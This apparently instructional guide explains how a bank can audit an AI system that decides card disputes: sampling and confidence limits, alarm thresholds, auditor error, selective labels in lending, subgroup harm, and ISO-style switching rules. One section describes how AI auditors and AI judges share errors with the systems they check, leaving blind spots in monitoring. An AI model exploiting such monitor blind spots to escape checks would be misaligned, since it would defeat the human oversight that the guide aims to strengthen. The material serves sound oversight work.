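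A risk-targeted sample consists of files that look suspicious, such as refusals with a mismatched address. Auditors find more errors per file this way, but they can't use the sample to estimate the overall error rate. If half of 100 targeted files are wrong, the bank has found 50 customers to refund but still doesn't know how many of the other 19,900 files are wrong.

An audit still needs some random sampling, however good its targeting becomes, because people can target only the faults they already suspect. The random sample also lets auditors estimate how many errors the targeting misses.

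The share of decisions that a firm reads is a poor measure of its audit, because the precision of the estimated error rate depends almost entirely on the number of files read. Arthurs worries about an insurer whose AI raises output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 and which then cuts its review from 10% to 5%. That insurer would read 250 files a week instead of 100, so its estimate of the error rate would improve. The higher volume is still a concern because a fault now harms five times as many people each week, so the insurer needs to find it sooner.

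### What a clean sample proves

Suppose auditors read 600 randomly chosen files and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.5%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. A board worried about severe harm might well prefer 99% confidence, for which the bank would divide 4.6 by the number of cases, giving a limit of about 0.8%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on early medical trials, gives a formula for other confidence levels.

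The bank can't rely on an audit to catch rare severe errors. By the same rule, it would need about 30,000 clean cases to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 disputes. That would mean reviewing every dispute for six weeks, at a cost of $600,000. If severe errors did occur at that rate, the bank would make two a month, and a monthly sample of 600 would contain one only about once every 17 months. The bank therefore has to prevent rare severe harm with hard limits, such as its cap on total refunds, and can use the audit to check that those limits work.

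### How quickly an audit notices a change

Suppose the bank spreads its 600 audits over four weeks, reading 150 random files a week, and treats eight or more errors in a week as an alarm. At the normal error rate of 2%, it expects three errors a week, and false alarms occur in about 1% of weeks. If an update raises the rate to 6%, the alarm sounds in about 68% of weeks, so the bank waits an average of about a week and a half for it. With 5,000 disputes a week, the update causes 200 extra errors a week, which cost about $44,000 in total before the alarm.

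| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait | Cost of extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 1% | No change to find | None |
| 3% | 8% | 12 weeks | $90,000 |
| 6% | 68% | 1.5 weeks | $44,000 |

The smaller deterioration does more damage because it lasts much longer. Combining the weekly counts helps a little. If the bank also raises an alarm at 19 errors in any four-week batch of 600 files, that rule alone would detect the 3% rate in about nine weeks on average, and it would raise false alarms about as often as the weekly rule.

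These waits assume that auditors finish each week's files within the week. If they are two weeks behind when the rate reaches 6%, the delay adds another $60,000 of errors, five times the bank's monthly spending on audits. A bank that can pay for either auditing more files or auditing them faster should usually clear the backlog first.

### When auditors miss errors

The discussion so far assumes that auditors find every error in the files they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, warns readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before being reassured that they found none. The same caution applies to an audit that finds no errors.

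If the bank's auditors find only four in five errors, 600 clean files show that the error rate is below about 0.6% instead of 0.5%, and the bank needs 37,500 clean cases instead of 30,000 to rule out the severe error. Missed errors affect the alarm more. At a true error rate of 6%, the chance of an alarm falls from 68% to 43% a week, and the extra errors cost about $69,000 before it sounds. If the bank knows what share of errors its auditors miss, it can lower the alarm threshold to seven errors. False alarms still occur in about 1% of weeks, and the cost falls to about $51,000.

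Auditors also mark some correct decisions as wrong. Let *s* be the share of errors they find, *f* the share of correct decisions they wrongly mark, and *a* the error rate they report. The true rate is then:

**e = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)**

If auditors find 80% of errors (*s*) and wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors (*f*), they will report an error rate of about 2.6% when the true rate is 2%. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in the reported rate, but about 10 of every 26 decisions marked as wrong are correct. The bank can estimate *s* and *f* by mixing in old files for which it has already established the correct decision, as it does when testing its reviewers.

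### Outcomes that nobody sees

An auditor can usually judge the headphones refusal from the file, but not a loan refusal, because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in bail decisions, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't see whether he would have returned for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model on approved borrowers misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

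*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually good evidence on the size of the problem. Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 applicants for small loans in Spain at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the applicants it accepted in the usual way. In the paper's simulation, a test on accepted borrowers predicted that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but 21% did.

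Random approval gives the clearest answer but costs the most. At those rates, Monedo's random sample contained about 530 more bad loans than 1,967 ordinary approvals would have. If the average loan is $375 and half of it is lost, as the paper assumes for illustration, the extra bad loans cost about $100,000. Randomising does much less harm where a wrong choice matters less. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that randomising 8% of decisions lowered the collector's performance score by about 0.5%, though it did not measure the full effect on cash collected.

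A lender can instead estimate the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues used existing credit scores to fill in likely outcomes for refused applicants many times over, then averaged the results. On Monedo's data, this predicted the model's real performance far better than ignoring refused applicants did. The method costs little, but the lender must keep data on people it turned away, which raises privacy questions. The estimate may also be wrong if staff refused people for reasons that aren't in the data.

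A more cautious lender can report a range. Suppose it accepts 70% of applicants and 10% of those default. If it assumes that the odds of default among refused applicants are between a third and three times the odds among accepted ones, then between 3.6% and 25% of refused applicants would have defaulted, and the default rate for all applicants would be between about 8% and 14.5%. The lender can narrow that range only with outcomes for refused applicants, not with more data on accepted borrowers. A credit bureau may be able to show whether refused applicants repaid a similar loan elsewhere.

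Mansouri's *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives lenders worried about their model's largest errors a way to choose which of these outcomes to look for first. The method ranks hidden cases by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. Mansouri tested it by hiding known loan repayments. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the same share was recovered at random. The lender has to justify the limit that the calculation assumes on how much hidden cases differ from visible ones.

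The dispute desk needs a different remedy when its files are incomplete. The bank could ask the courier for its delivery photographs and telephone a random sample of refused customers, including those who never complained. It would learn more this way than by refunding 100 refused customers at random, which would cost perhaps $12,000 and wouldn't show whether their parcels arrived.

### Harm to a small group

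A low overall error rate can hide a high rate for a small group of customers. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 monthly disputes come from customers who write in a language other than English, and the system gets 20% of them, or 80, wrong. If it makes 320 errors in the other 19,600 disputes, a rate of 1.6%, the overall rate is still 2%, which doesn't look unusual.

A random sample of 600 would contain about 12 of these customers and two or three of the errors, too few to reveal a pattern. Even if all 12 files had no errors, the group's error rate could be as high as 22%. The bank needs a separate sample of the group. Reading 100 of its files would cost $2,000 and find about 20 errors, enough to show that the rate is probably between 13% and 29%.

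The bank can't review such a sample for every possible group each month, and if it tests 20 groups at the usual 95% standard, it should expect about one false alarm even when nothing is wrong. It could rotate through the groups, recheck any worrying result on fresh files, and always include groups with a known reason for difficulty, such as customers in large apartment buildings. It may not be able to form some groups at all. For example, American law generally stops lenders from asking credit applicants about their race, so a bank that wants to check for racial differences often has to estimate race from names and addresses, which adds errors.

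### Who reads the files

Auditors should work outside the disputes department, and neither the supplier nor the owner of the mandate should set their pay. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC ties the independence of testing to the importance of the AI use, so a bank could let the department check its own letter templates while someone else audits refusals.

Auditors should also decide each dispute from the evidence, without seeing the system's answer or its summary. Software compares the two answers only after the auditor has recorded a decision with reasons. If they differ, the system isn't necessarily wrong, since auditors make mistakes too, so a second auditor decides the case from the same evidence without knowing which answer came from the system.

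In the heart-sound trial, recording an answer first didn't protect physicians, because they could still change it after seeing the AI's advice. The bank should therefore keep an auditor's first answer in the record. It should also give a second auditor some of the files where the first auditor's answer matches the system's, since both may have missed the same address. A second audit of 60 files a month costs $1,200.

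### Using AI to audit AI

An AI auditor could read every dispute for a fraction of what a person would cost. The main worry is that it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks, even if different companies built the two.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong answers would give a third. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark the answers of others, it gave weaker models higher marks than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. A bank therefore can't assume that a stronger model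 will be a strict auditor.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses. They estimated how much independent evidence a panel provides from the number of judges, *n*, and the average correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

Ten smaller models used as judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their errors were much less correlated with those of the smaller models, so a weaker auditor from a different tier may add more evidence than a second strong one. The equivalent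 number of independent judges doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right, and the three leading models voting together still beat the mixed panel on the main test.

Other experiments also found shared errors between AI judges. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges from two model families gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. None of these studies used card disputes, so the overlap in errors at a bank could be smaller or larger.

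An AI auditor can still be worth having. Suppose one reads all 20,000 disputes at 10 cents each. Like the system, it accepts any courier scan, so it misses all 200 address errors, but it flags 180 of the other 200 errors. If it also flags 2% of the correct decisions, people have 572 files to check, and the audit costs about $13,400 in total. The bank corrects 180 errors, compared with the 12 it would find by reading 600 random files for $12,000.

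The AI auditor is much worse at measuring the error rate. After people had checked its flags, the bank would report 0.9% when the true rate was 2%, and 200 of the 220 missed errors would have the same cause. The bank should use AI to choose extra files for people to read, and have only human auditors review the random sample. They would find 12 errors in an average month, of which the AI would have missed six or seven. This would show the bank that its AI auditor has a blind spot and roughly how large it is. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend checking AI judges against a small set of trusted answers. Ordinary software that compares two addresses is also useful, because it doesn't share a language model's tendencies.

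### What each result triggers

Manufacturers have long had rules for inspecting more when quality falls and less when it stays high. The best known are in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for checking goods by sample. Its third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 text in January. According to ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026*, the standard can also apply to records and administrative procedures, so a bank may reasonably borrow from it.

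An inspector draws a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a software company's guide to the 1999 edition, explains how the results change later inspections:

- **Normal to tightened:** the inspector refuses two batches out of any five or fewer in a row.
- **Tightened to normal:** the inspector accepts five batches in a row.
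- **Tightened to discontinued:** the inspector refuses five batches during tightened inspection, and acceptance by sampling stops until quality improves.
- **Normal to reduced:** the producer builds up a score of at least 30, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees.
- **Reduced to normal:** the inspector refuses a single batch, or production becomes irregular.

A batch usually adds three points to the score if it would have passed a slightly stricter test; otherwise the score returns to zero. A producer therefore needs at least ten very good batches in a row to earn lighter inspection, but loses it after a single bad batch.

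The bank can treat each week's disputes as a batch, but it can't hold back a bad batch as a factory can, because its decisions have already reached customers. After a bad week, the bank also has to search for the people affected.

| Result in 150 random files a week | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Six or more errors in two of any five weeks | Tightened audit: it reads 300 files a week and looks for a common cause |
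| Eight or more errors in one week | It holds new refusals, or returns them to sign-off, and reads 300 extra files within two days |
| A severe error or an unexplained breach of the mandate | It suspends that type of decision until it finds the cause |
| An error whose cause could repeat | It starts a look-back, whatever the overall rate |
| Five good weeks in a row under the tightened audit | It returns to 150 files |
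| Five bad weeks under the tightened audit | It ends the delegation; the committee must approve any restart |
| Ten very good weeks in a row with no material change to the system | Reduced audit of 75 files, if the head of risk agrees |

At the normal error rate, the rule in the first row would tighten the audit by mistake in about 6% of five-week periods. At a 3% error rate, it would correctly tighten the audit in about 46% of them, so it detects slow deterioration better than the alarm at eight.

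Sign-off may be a weak response to an alarm. If the system now gets 6% of disputes wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, 3% still get through, which is more than before the fault. Pausing refusals is safer while nobody knows the cause. The bank normally has two billing cycles to resolve a dispute, so a pause of a few days will rarely make it miss the deadline.

The reduced audit saves $1,500 a week, but with a sample of 75 files and an alarm at five errors, the bank would take about two weeks to notice a rise in the error rate to 6%, and the extra errors would cost about $64,000 instead of $44,000. On those figures, the smaller sample saves money only if such a fault occurs less often than about once every 13 weeks. ISO's new edition also lets inspectors skip whole batches from a reliable producer, but that seems unwise for a dispute system because an update in a skipped week could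 go unnoticed until the next sample.

The standard assumes one production process, and inspectors have to treat different processes separately. By the same logic, a new model version should return to the normal audit even if its predecessor had a good record.

### Look-backs and compensation

Suppose an auditor finds the headphones error in April. The bank first preserves its logs and fixes the system, or stops it from refusing such disputes, so that no more customers are affected. It then runs old disputes through earlier versions of the system to find out when the fault began. If the fault dates from January, the bank searches three months of refusals for addresses that differ.

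At 400 mismatches a month, half of them harmless, the search produces 1,200 files. People reread them at a cost of $24,000 and find 600 wrongful refusals. Refunds averaging $120 come to $72,000. The bank should also repay any interest and late fees the refusals caused, and correct any missed payments it reported to credit agencies. It should pay without asking customers to apply, since many gave up months ago and won't answer a letter.

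The search may have been too narrow, so someone who didn't write the search rule should draw a random sample from the other 22,800 refusals of those months. If she reads 300 and finds no error of the same kind, the rule of three puts the rate below 1%, which still allows for up to 228 missed customers. The board can decide whether to read more, but it shouldn't announce that the bank has found everyone. Morrison Foerster lists customer remediation among the subjects that the OCC suggests for internal reports, so the board should see the number of customers repaid as well as the number of errors found.

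### Signs of a failing audit

Late reviews are the easiest sign of a weak audit to spot. A team that finishes reviewing January's files in April is assessing a system that may have changed twice since then, and its warnings come too late to limit the damage. A bank should report the age of its oldest unreviewed file next to the error rate.

Findings that lead to no changes are more serious. If the audit reports mismatched addresses in January, February and March and nobody adds a check, the bank is spending $12,000 a month to record that it knew about a problem and failed to fix it. Each finding needs an owner, a deadline and a later test showing that the fix worked. Internal audit can check this by tracing what happened to ten old findings.

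The system's owner should never choose the sample. Even a well-meaning owner might leave out disputes still under appeal because they seem unfinished, and those decisions are the most likely to be wrong. Software should draw the files at random after the decisions take effect, and internal audit should be able to repeat the draw and get the same list. Auditors should record every file they replace, because a file with missing evidence is easy to swap for a tidier one.

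An audit can also find suspiciously few errors. At a true error rate of 2%, the chance of finding no errors in 600 files is about 1 in 180,000. If the invented bank's auditors report no errors for a month soon after finding 12, the system may have improved, but it is at least as likely that the auditors have started to see its answers before giving their own. The bank should plant some known errors in the next sample before it reduces the audit.
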